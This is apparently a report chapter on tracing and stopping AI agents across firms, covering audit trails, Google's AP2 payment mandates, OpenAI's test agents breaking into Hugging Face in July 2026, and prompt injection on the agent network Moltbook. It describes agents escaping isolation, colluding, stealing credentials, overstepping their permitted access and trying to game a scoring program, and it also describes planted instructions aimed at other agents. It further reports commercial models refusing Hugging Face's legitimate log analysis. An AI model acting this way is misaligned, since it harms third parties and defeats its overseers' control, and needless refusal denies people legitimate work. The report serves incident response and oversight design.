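As of early December 2026, Rule 613 is still in force and the database is running. But on 20 November the SEC proposed rescinding the rule, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Under the proposal, the SEC would own and run the database with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same data as now. Comments close on 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a decision.

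Legis1 lists Nasdaq, Cboe, Citadel and FINRA among the supporters of congressional funding. Joint ownership seems to have been a weak point, because the 29 exchanges and associations that had to govern the system would each have preferred someone else to pay for it.

### Signed mandates for agent purchases

Rule 613 has no equivalent for agents that shop. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that companies can adopt by agreement. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that payment systems assume a person presses "buy". When an agent does so, neither the shop nor the bank can tell whether the user wanted the purchase or the agent misunderstood.

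AP2 therefore has the user sign mandates, digital documents that record what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what it may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An "open" mandate only sets limits, and the agent then makes a "closed" one for a particular purchase. Anyone with the signer's public key can check which key signed a mandate and whether its contents have changed since.

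AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires the screen where the user approves a mandate, and every check the other parties make, to run on ordinary code without a language model.

Suppose the glove buyer pays by company card, and the purchasing manager will be on a plane when the agent finds a seller. The purchase would run like this:

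1. The agent drafts open mandates for 2,000 units of work gloves at no more than $5,000 in total. The manager reads them on the trusted screen and approves them with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them with the manager's key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should carry an expiry time.
2. The agent chooses a supplier, whose system draws up a checkout listing the goods and the price, and signs it.
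3. The agent makes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents that would change if anybody altered them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card credentials, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures and the $5,000 limit, consults the card network if necessary, and issues a token for this purchase.
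5. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, whose system confirms that the goods match both its own checkout and the manager's limits.
6. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the supplier signs a checkout receipt.

This procedure would probably have stopped the original mistake. At $2 a pair, 2,000 pairs cost $4,000 and 2,000 cartons cost $200,000. The supplier's system would accept the quantity, because "2,000 units" could mean pairs or cartons. But the credential provider would refuse the $200,000 payment because it exceeds the spending limit, which is set in dollars, a unit both firms interpret the same way.

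### Who sees the purchase and who can stop it

Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce, the card networks' own services for agent purchases, also give the agent a token in place of the card number. The merchant still learns what it is selling, while the banks mainly learn about the payment. The payment mandate can travel with the usual request for the bank's approval, and PayPal explains that it tells the card's issuer and the network that an agent is involved and whether the user was present. Under AP2, the glove purchase would divide up as follows:

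| Party | What it signs or issues | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | The open mandates | The limits, before signing | Nothing directly, after signing |
| Shopping agent | The closed mandates | The whole purchase, except the card details | The purchase, until it hands over the token |
| Supplier | The checkout and its receipt | The goods, the price and the limits on what the agent may buy | The sale; it can also ask the manager to confirm |
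| Credential provider and card network | The payment token | The amount and the limits on payment | The token |
| Payment processor, for the supplier's bank (the acquirer) | The payment receipt | The amount, the token and the hash of the checkout | The payment |
| Bank that issued the card | Its approval or refusal | The amount, and that an agent was involved | The payment, or the card itself |

The manager has little power in the last column. The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but it provides no procedure for revoking it before then. To stop a purchase, the manager must have the bank or the credential provider block the card, which also stops every other purchase on it.

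The protection against duplicate purchases also has a weakness, because it relies on the agent to follow a rule and the protocol assumes that the agent may misbehave. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. Otherwise it could buy the gloves from two suppliers under one approval. If the agent broke this rule, neither supplier would see the other's sale, so the credential provider would probably have to notice that the same mandate had come in twice.

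### What a dispute would use

If the gloves are wrong, an investigator needs the two mandates and the two receipts. The investigator recomputes the hash of the checkout, confirms that both mandates refer to it, matches each receipt to its mandate and checks again that the purchase was within the limits. If these checks pass, no signer can easily deny what it approved. For example, a supplier that delivered cotton gloves could not easily deny that it had signed a checkout for leather ones.

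AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents, how a bank would obtain them or how it should decide the dispute. The supplier and the company behind the shopping agent may hold the only copies of the checkout mandate, and either could be the party at fault. The specification says an automated way to request the mandate would be useful, but does not yet define one. It also doesn't settle who pays. The mandates are meant to give the card networks evidence for developing their own liability rules.

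### A spending limit that changed too late

The example from Reid and colleagues of an agent whose spending limit fell from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation shows how little even a complete log can do at the time. Suppose the agent agrees to pay $14,000, and the two firms keep these records:

| Time | Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Buyer's authorisation system | Agent requests its limit and receives the answer $20,000 |
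| 9:01 | Supplier | Buyer's agent presents signed proof of a $20,000 limit |
| 9:40 | Buyer's authorisation system | Finance manager cuts the limit to $10,000 |
| 9:55 | Buyer's agent | Accepts an offer at $14,000, relying on the 9:00 answer |
| 9:55 | Supplier | Receives the signed acceptance and confirms the order |

Together, the logs show that the cut came fifteen minutes before the deal and that the agent never checked again, so the buyer knows what to fix. But the order stands unless the supplier agrees to cancel it, and the supplier's log shows only a properly authorised sale. If the finance manager had made the cut 30 milliseconds before the agent accepted, timestamps from two clocks, each accurate to 50 milliseconds, would not show which came first.

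AP2's checks would not catch this mistake either, because they compare the purchase with the mandate the user signed. A price of $14,000 is within a signed limit of $20,000, and every signature would be valid. A mandate that expired after ten minutes would have forced the agent to get a new approval, but somebody at the buyer would have had to approve six mandates an hour.

Making the cut at a point the purchase has to pass through would take less work. If the finance manager had lowered the limit on the company card, the bank would have declined the payment at 9:55, whatever limit the agent was using.

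### Building a log with several owners

Readers of a log that spans several organisations need to know which agent made each entry and who is responsible for that agent. AP2 ties a mandate to the agent's key but does not establish who runs the agent. Eco, a payments company, says Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol fills this gap by adding a signed identity to the agent's web requests.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general approach, which gives each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information about the system, including its safety certifications. They could also find out whom to contact to shut it down, which the warehouse manager in the glove case needed to know on Friday evening.

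Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that agents will need shared systems for tying their actions to a person or company, much as the web needed common protocols for secure connections. An agent's identity also has to be hard to discard. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent with a bad record can come back under a new identity.

Industry bodies are now trying to agree on how this should work. The FIDO Alliance, best known for the passkeys that replace passwords, has a working group on authenticating agents, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and another on payments, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible design for recording what a user authorised. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working on the identity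 and authorisation of agents. The firms chairing the FIDO groups know the technology well, but some are also likely to be parties to the disputes in which these records are used as evidence.

The log must also show whether anyone has changed it. Google describes Verifiable Intent's log as "tamper-proof", although tamper-evident is the more usual claim for signed records. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The log's owner could still rewrite everything from that entry onwards undetected unless somebody else holds a copy of a later hash. Firms can guard against this by sending one another their latest hash every few minutes. Each hash fixes the log's contents at that moment without revealing them.

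Finally, the separate logs need common identifiers, as in the CAT. The glove order would have to keep the same number from the purchasing agent to the sales agent, the booking agent and the factory making replacement stock. Reid and colleagues also suggest taint tracing, in which each instruction or piece of data carries a tag showing where it entered the system. If a false instruction spread from one firm's agent to the others, the tags would show investigators where it came from.

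### Why a complete-looking log can mislead

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a record, but the record may still be false. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may claim to have completed a job it never finished. Its signature on that claim would still be valid. A report from the other party helps if that party could observe the event. The buyer's warehouse can confirm that fifty pallets arrived, but not that the supplier packed them on Thursday.

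The trail also stops wherever someone keeps no record. A broker that wants to trade US shares must accept the CAT's reporting rules, but a contract binds only the firms that signed it. If the carrier's subcontractor has not signed, the shared log ends when the second truck leaves the depot. AP2 has a similar gap, because its current version does not cover purchases that a shopping agent delegates to another agent.

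Some harm would not appear in any firm's messages. Reid and colleagues cite research finding that margins at German petrol stations in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing software. The programs had no way to communicate with each other. Each seller's log would show only a program responding to its rivals' prices. An investigator would need prices from the whole market to see the pattern, and a central database would suit this much better than scattered private records.

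However, firms have good reasons not to share all their records. By sharing its log, the supplier may reveal what it pays the factory, and the buyer may reveal how much more it would have paid by sharing its purchasing agent's log. AP2 shows each party only the limits it needs to check, so the supplier need not learn about the $5,000 ceiling. This protects the buyer's bargaining position, but the other parties can't see the whole purchase unless a dispute brings the documents together.

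The three glove firms could agree to keep their full logs private, share only order numbers and hashes, and open the relevant entries to an arbitrator if something went wrong. Without that agreement, they might have to wait for a court to order disclosure. Reid and colleagues recommend naming the arbitrator and the standard of evidence in advance, because each firm may otherwise insist that its own agent acted correctly.

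## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had records of the attack but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI, which had records of the agents' activity, did not know that an attack had taken place. The two companies had no shared procedure for comparing their records, and the agents were identified as OpenAI's a week after the intrusion ended.

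The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find the limits of its models' abilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they bypassed both restrictions, pooled what they learned and used it to enter Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and roughly 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

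OpenAI gave the three investigators more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, but its response to the incident was outside their scope. Most of what is known about the response therefore comes from the two companies. CrowdStrike, a security firm working with OpenAI's lawyers, helped check OpenAI's main findings.

### From the first warning to the final reports

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The time of the last recorded action comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze of a longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. All times are in UTC.

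| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Agents use other people's leaked credentials to create repositories on the site |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server; staff find that agents had taken it over, rebuild it and resume testing | |
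| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11 July | | Agents first extract data from a production server, at 04:38 |
| 13 July | | Staff cut network access; the last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | | The company announces the intrusion, source unknown, and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
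| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and contact the company | Staff recognise the credentials, and the two companies make the link |
| 21 July | The company publishes its first account | |
| 26 August | The company publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood's investigators publish theirs | |

Perez says OpenAI took four days to trace the attack, which is the time from Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI traced it seven days after the agents' last recorded action and nine days after the first theft of data.

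### Stopping agents without knowing whose they were

Hugging Face could act without first identifying the attacker. It closed the route the agents had used to enter, cut their network access, revoked the credentials they had taken and rebuilt the affected machines. It needed nobody's permission because the systems were its own. The automatic pause in the futures market during the Flash Crash likewise did not require anyone to identify who was responsible. Perez points out that Hugging Face's stop came from a private firm's own defences, not from any law on AI.

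Hugging Face could have acted sooner. Several of its security tools had produced warnings, but according to noze, nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. SANS, a security training institute, says the early probes were each too weak to trigger an escalation. A monitoring system that used language models to sort the warnings eventually connected them. The first data theft happened early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

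Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports, citing Hugging Face, that the agents were inside for about three days before they were detected. In OpenAI's timeline, less than two and a half days passed between the first theft and the last recorded action, so the three-day figure is either rounded up or includes some of the preparation.

The attack was also shrinking before Hugging Face cut it off. The company's reconstruction contains 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Something at OpenAI may therefore have ended part of the attack without anyone there knowing an attack was under way.

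Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. It first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but the safeguards of the providers, which had no part in the incident, blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to noze, the models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

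*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base. That server was running an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Much of the reconstruction of the intrusion relied on those logs, which Hugging Face would not have had if the agents had attacked it directly from OpenAI's network.

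The known harm to customers was small. The passage Schneier quotes lists five datasets, apparently related to the tests, and some records of search queries. But SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because stray test code looked just like malicious software. Thompson Coburn (2026), a law firm, credits the recovery to good records, people who could interpret them, and clear authority to isolate and rebuild systems. Many smaller companies lack at least one of these.

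Hugging Face could not stop the agents themselves. OpenAI continued testing for another six days, during which agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

### OpenAI's earlier chances to stop

OpenAI controlled the test runs, the models and the agents' route to the internet, and it had at least three warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. The team saw the first in late May. The second came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were leaving messages for one another, but the on-call staff did not think the test had to stop.

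The third warning came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server that supplied them with software packages. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness they had found and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were back on the internet.

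Axios reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI thought it had solved the problem. It had dealt with the weakness but not with the agents' tendency to look for others. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a team had seen the message exchange in May and responders had seen it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response were not aware of it or its significance. Perez's mismatch between those who recognise a danger and those who can act on it had arisen inside one company, even though no contract or competing interest stood in the way.

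Until then, the accidental crash had probably interrupted the agents more than any deliberate control. A circuit breaker could have interrupted them deliberately. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, and Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. But the agents were misusing a server meant for something else, so somebody would have had to think of counting messages there.

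OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests after the alert of 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of its stores. Some agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind, so OpenAI would also have had to clear up after the earlier runs, not just end them.

Shutting down the model responsible took longer still. OpenAI owned all the agents, but it needed ten days to find everything it wanted to stop. By 23 July, its staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since found.

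### How the companies made the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim on 17 July, when each company had part of the explanation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this enquiry to 16 July. Either way, the companies were in touch at least three days before they realised they were dealing with the same agents.

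On 20 July, while cleaning up after the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker it was investigating had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that it had come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

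That last detail could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI first. In its announcement on 16 July, Hugging Face did not mention the name and said it did not know which model was behind the attack. The name alone would have proved little, because an attacker can pass traffic through an innocent company's server, but it would have been a good reason to call OpenAI.

At least five organisations had some part of the evidence or some means of responding:

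| Organisation | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning, actions and messages | The test runs, the models and the route to the internet |
| Hugging Face | Activity on its own servers; later, some logs from the agents' outside base | Access to its servers; use of its stolen credentials |
| Modal and its customer | Probably the activity in the customer's application | That application |
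| The storage company, which OpenAI does not name | Probably the files in one user's account | That account |
| JFrog | The weaknesses that OpenAI reported | Nothing directly; it could repair its software |

To find the link earlier, OpenAI needed the account names, network addresses and times in Hugging Face's logs. Hugging Face needed to know which of its credentials the agents held, where else they had been and whether OpenAI had stopped them.

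An emergency contact at OpenAI would have helped only if Hugging Face had suspected OpenAI. Through a shared incident channel, a victim could alert all the large AI developers at once without knowing which one was responsible. If Hugging Face had sent the name of the storage account through such a channel on 13 July, OpenAI could have searched its records for it and might have stopped its tests almost a week earlier. Companies could also share stolen credentials through the channel as hashes, to avoid spreading working passwords.

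Sending the message on 13 July would mostly have helped OpenAI, whose own network was the next target, because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out. To protect Hugging Face, the message would have had to go out on 11 July, before anyone there had connected the warnings. Each developer would also have to search both its test systems and its commercial service for activity that its staff believed the test environment made impossible.

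An identifier attached to each agent would probably not have helped. These agents used other people's credentials and worked through other companies' servers, so Hugging Face would have seen those identities instead. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems that no legitimate user has reason to use. Any attempt to use them would reveal an intruding agent, whoever owned it.

### Corrections to the first account

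OpenAI disclosed the link on 21 July, a day after finding it. The quick disclosure gave other companies an early warning but would have given them an incomplete idea of what to look for, because OpenAI (2026) named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, one as a relay and another to store data. It had also found a few such cases in other tests.

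The first account attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model", but did not give the number of agents. OpenAI later said that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, that it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had done most of the damage. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the later figure of roughly 700 agents with an earlier belief that there had been one or two.

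In July OpenAI also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, which concerned OpenAI's own network. The August report said that nothing in this alert indicated a connection with Hugging Face, and that earlier signs could have led to a faster response.

Both companies first thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. By OpenAI's later account, most of the agents already had the required answers but feared that the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check.

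OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways nobody intended. The distinction affects the decision to restart. After a security problem, staff can restart once they have closed the hole, as OpenAI did on 7 July, but after misaligned behaviour they also need evidence that the model will not look for another one.

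The independent investigation has limits. The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading and say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, although they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. An outside review of how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings would be just as useful.

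### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's most important change to its stopping procedure is a 30-minute time limit for the most severe alerts. If the staff on call can't establish in that time that an alert is false, they must pause the activity. Before this change, on 27 June, they had let an unexplained test continue, much as Knight Capital's staff left a faulty program running while they looked for the cause.

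The system that monitors the agents' written reasoning is meant to notify staff within another 30 minutes, so a pause could take about an hour. That would have been fast enough to limit the damage in July, when the agents needed nearly 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

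OpenAI says this monitoring system, which did not cover the tests in July, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI also gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders, which may prevent another refusal during an emergency. OpenAI's plan makes clearer who may stop or restart a test and who should notify affected organisations. Even with both measures, a victim that doesn't know the source of an intrusion wouldn't know whom to call.

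### How far the case applies to commercial agents

The July incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary commercial agents will attack other companies. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, removed their usual safeguards and given some of them far more time to think than its customers' agents get. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI later found that, in the same test, its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

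Models other than the prototype have behaved this way too. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8 to 14% of attempts, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than its target about half the time. These were also hacking tests, so the results don't show how an agent would behave in other tasks, such as buying gloves.

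The case is more informative about how two companies respond, because control would be divided in much the same way for a commercial agent. The affected firm can refuse the agent and repair its own systems, but only the deployer or provider can end the run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that companies' agents can harm suppliers and strangers who never agreed to the risk, with examples such as a sales team's agent that deletes a supplier's data.

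The source of an intrusion could be harder to find if the agents belonged to several organisations. All the agents in July belonged to OpenAI, which kept detailed transcripts and admitted responsibility the day after it linked its agents to the intrusion. Hugging Face also had security specialists and the computers to run a large model of its own. A small supplier might lack these resources and face agents from several owners, some of whom kept no logs or had good reason to deny involvement.

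Detection could also be harder. The agents at Hugging Face behaved like the intruders its tools were designed to detect. The purchasing agent that ordered too many gloves used its own credentials to place a valid order, so it would not have triggered those tools.

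## Moltbook: agents of many owners on one platform

OpenAI owned every agent that broke into Hugging Face, so it could shut them all down once it understood what had happened. No single company has that power on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because the agents belong to thousands of people. The site opened on 28 January 2026 and works much like the discussion forum Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, while people may only watch. Matt Schlicht, who created the site with Ben Parr, said that AI had written all of its code.

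Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw connects a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini to the owner's messaging accounts and other tools, and runs through a checklist of tasks every 30 minutes. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the owner's settings stay on that machine, where Moltbook cannot access them. Reid and colleagues note that people at home can start such an agent without asking a risk or compliance department.

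According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an owner adds an agent to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions from the platform. The file adds a task to the agent's checklist: fetch a second file from Moltbook's server every half-hour and follow it. Moltbook, or anyone who broke into the server, could therefore change what thousands of other people's agents did by editing that second file.

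### How many agents, and whose?

Moltbook reported about 1.5 million agents at the end of January and, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), 2,852,409 on 3 March. These numbers mostly reflect how easy it was to register. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security firm Wiz, explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the 1.5 million agents, or 12%, posted or commented during the study.

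Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database, an average of 88 agents each. That average is probably misleading, because many of the 1.5 million agents may have had no recorded owner. Registering an agent took a single request without a login, and a person claimed the agent afterwards.

By 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues had found 106,916 accounts on the social network X that people had used to claim agents. Only eight had more than one agent. This doesn't show how many people owned agents, because Moltbook intended each X account to have one agent and anyone can open several accounts. About 71% of the accounts had a default picture and no biography. People may have opened some of these just to register more agents, though many ordinary users also leave their profiles blank.

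It is also hard to tell which posts came from agents acting on their own. Wiz found that people could post directly under an agent's name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous activity from human-influenced activity by the timing of posts, reasoning that OpenClaw acts on a schedule and people don't. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

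A person can schedule posts too, so regular timing proves little. Li tested the method mainly against an outage after which owners had to reconnect their agents, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. More than 100,000 accounts were certainly active, but nobody knows how many people ran them.

### Instructions for other people's agents

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its owner. Agents on Moltbook constantly read what strangers' agents write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single planted instruction could therefore cascade from agent to agent across the whole network.

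Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, looked for such instructions in the site's first 72 hours. They collected 19,802 posts, a little under half of the total, and 2,812 comments, about 1% of the total. They counted 506 posts with instructions aimed at other agents, 2.6% of the sampled posts, and rated the overall risk as critical.

Riegler and Gautam counted attempts and did not measure how many agents obeyed the 506 posts, although they describe some of the techniques as effective. They also don't explain how they identified an instruction, so the count may include posts that quoted an attack to warn others. There were fewer than 506 attackers, because one account wrote 60 of the posts, nearly all identical, asking agents to vote for a post and follow an account.

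A later test gives better evidence that agents followed strangers' instructions. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that the firm's researchers published posts with a harmless instruction to visit a web page. In less than a week, the page received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. Other agents also republished versions of the posts, spreading them beyond the researchers' accounts. The test doesn't show how many agents would have followed a harmful instruction.

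### Posts that anyone could edit

On 31 January, Wiz reported that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. It contained the secret key of every agent, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. According to BeyondMachines, the keys were the only proof of identity that Moltbook required, so anyone who copied a key could post as its agent.

Moltbook's first repairs stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive data, but Wiz then found that anyone could still edit existing posts without logging in, and confirmed this by changing one. An attacker could have added instructions to a post that thousands of agents were already reading, and the instructions would have appeared under the original author's name. The flaw also made the audit trail less reliable, because an investigator can't be sure that posts from that period are unchanged.

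Moltbook closed the first hole 83 minutes after receiving Wiz's report and blocked the editing 13 minutes after Wiz discovered it. The whole exchange took a little over three hours. Jameson O'Reilly, a researcher who had found the open database independently, had more trouble making contact and spent several hours trying to reach the founders through social media, according to BeyondMachines.

### Closing the site

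Moltbook also took the whole site offline, for about 44 hours by Li's account, and reset every agent's key. The reset made any stolen keys useless without anyone having to work out who had copied them, but it cut off every legitimate agent until its owner reconnected it.

Closing the site was the broadest stop available to Moltbook, but it affected only what agents did there. An agent's other work could continue, and its memory files might still contain instructions it had read before the site closed. Some of the exposed private messages also contained OpenAI API keys, which only OpenAI or the keys' owners could cancel.

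Harmful instructions could also reach OpenClaw agents through add-ons from ClawHub, a separate site over which Moltbook had no control. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake add-ons there that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected users' computers.

The other parties could stop different things, but there is little sign that they acted:

| Party | What it could stop | What it is known to have done | What would continue |
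|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Posts, accounts, keys and the whole site | Suspended accounts, reset all keys and closed the site for about 44 hours | The agents' work elsewhere; add-ons from ClawHub |
| Model providers | An owner's access to their models | No known cut-off over Moltbook | Agents that switched to another provider's model |
| Owners | Their own agents | Many seem to have abandoned theirs | Everyone else's agents |
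| Public authorities | People and companies they could identify and had legal power over | No known order to halt | Owners and servers in other countries |

Owners had the most complete way to stop an agent, since they could disconnect it from Moltbook or switch it off. Many agents did go silent, though probably because their owners lost interest. Of 629 early accounts that looked autonomous to Li, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the two-week study.

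A model provider could have stopped an agent without the owner's help, but it would first have had to match the agent's Moltbook account to one of its customers. Cutting off that customer would also have stopped anything else they were using the model for, such as answering email.

### Limits that some accounts ignored

After the site reopened, Moltbook relied mainly on rules in its instruction files. One of these, from 31 January, limited each agent to 100 comments a day. Moltbook's server did not hold four accounts to this limit on 5 February. Together they posted 118,199 comments that day, when the rule would have allowed 400.

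When several of the four accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this as evidence that one operator controlled all four, but their comments varied enough that several people may have been involved. The four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's data. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected more data and found a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day around that time, so the four accounts' share of all Moltbook comments was probably much smaller.

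The four accounts posted very little after that day. Li attributes the drop to action by the platform but doesn't say what the platform did, and the operator may instead have finished. Other accounts soon began posting thousands of comments each.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare agents' behaviour before and after each change:

| Date | Change | What followed |
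|---|---|---|
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts fell by 83%, but their share of the forum only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a new post becomes public; looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the share marked as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
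| About 1 March | Agents told not to post merely because time has passed | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits work but general advice does not. Their figures only partly support this. The week before the 8 February change included the burst of comments, which probably exaggerates the fall in activity. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, so some must have exceeded the limit of three.

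In March, Moltbook edited a file, and agents on machines it did not control then posted about half as much, although the data cover only a few days after the change. An operator could use such a file as a circuit breaker by adding an instruction to stop posting whenever traffic crosses a threshold. This would slow only the agents that follow the file. Someone could still flood the site with a separate program that ignores it, so the server also has to reject excess posts.

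### Why a market with licensed members is easier to halt

Moltbook has an operator and rules, but the operator has authority only on its own website. Elsewhere, the agents are in what the opening section called an open setting. Zenity Labs found that Moltbook suspended an account for 24 hours for posting the same text twice, and for a week for doing it again. Extra accounts were easy to create, so this punished the account more than the person behind it, whereas a stockbroker that loses its licence can't return the next morning under another name.

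Controls that count activity per account are also weaker when accounts are easy to create. If each account is limited to 100 comments a day, one person can post 10,000 by using 100 accounts. The same person can vote from many accounts to make an idea look popular among agents that appear to have different owners. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this person can also deny owning any of the agents.

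A limit on the site's total traffic, like the US market-wide circuit breaker, would work no matter how many accounts were involved. But anyone with enough accounts could trip it on purpose and silence everybody else.

Moltbook could make identities harder to obtain by requiring a deposit or a passport check. Either would drive away some honest owners, and a passport check would give more personal data to a site that had just exposed its users' email addresses. The identity standards being developed for agents could help if other sites adopted them too. Google DeepMind has proposed walled-off agent markets, which would apply controls when agents enter.

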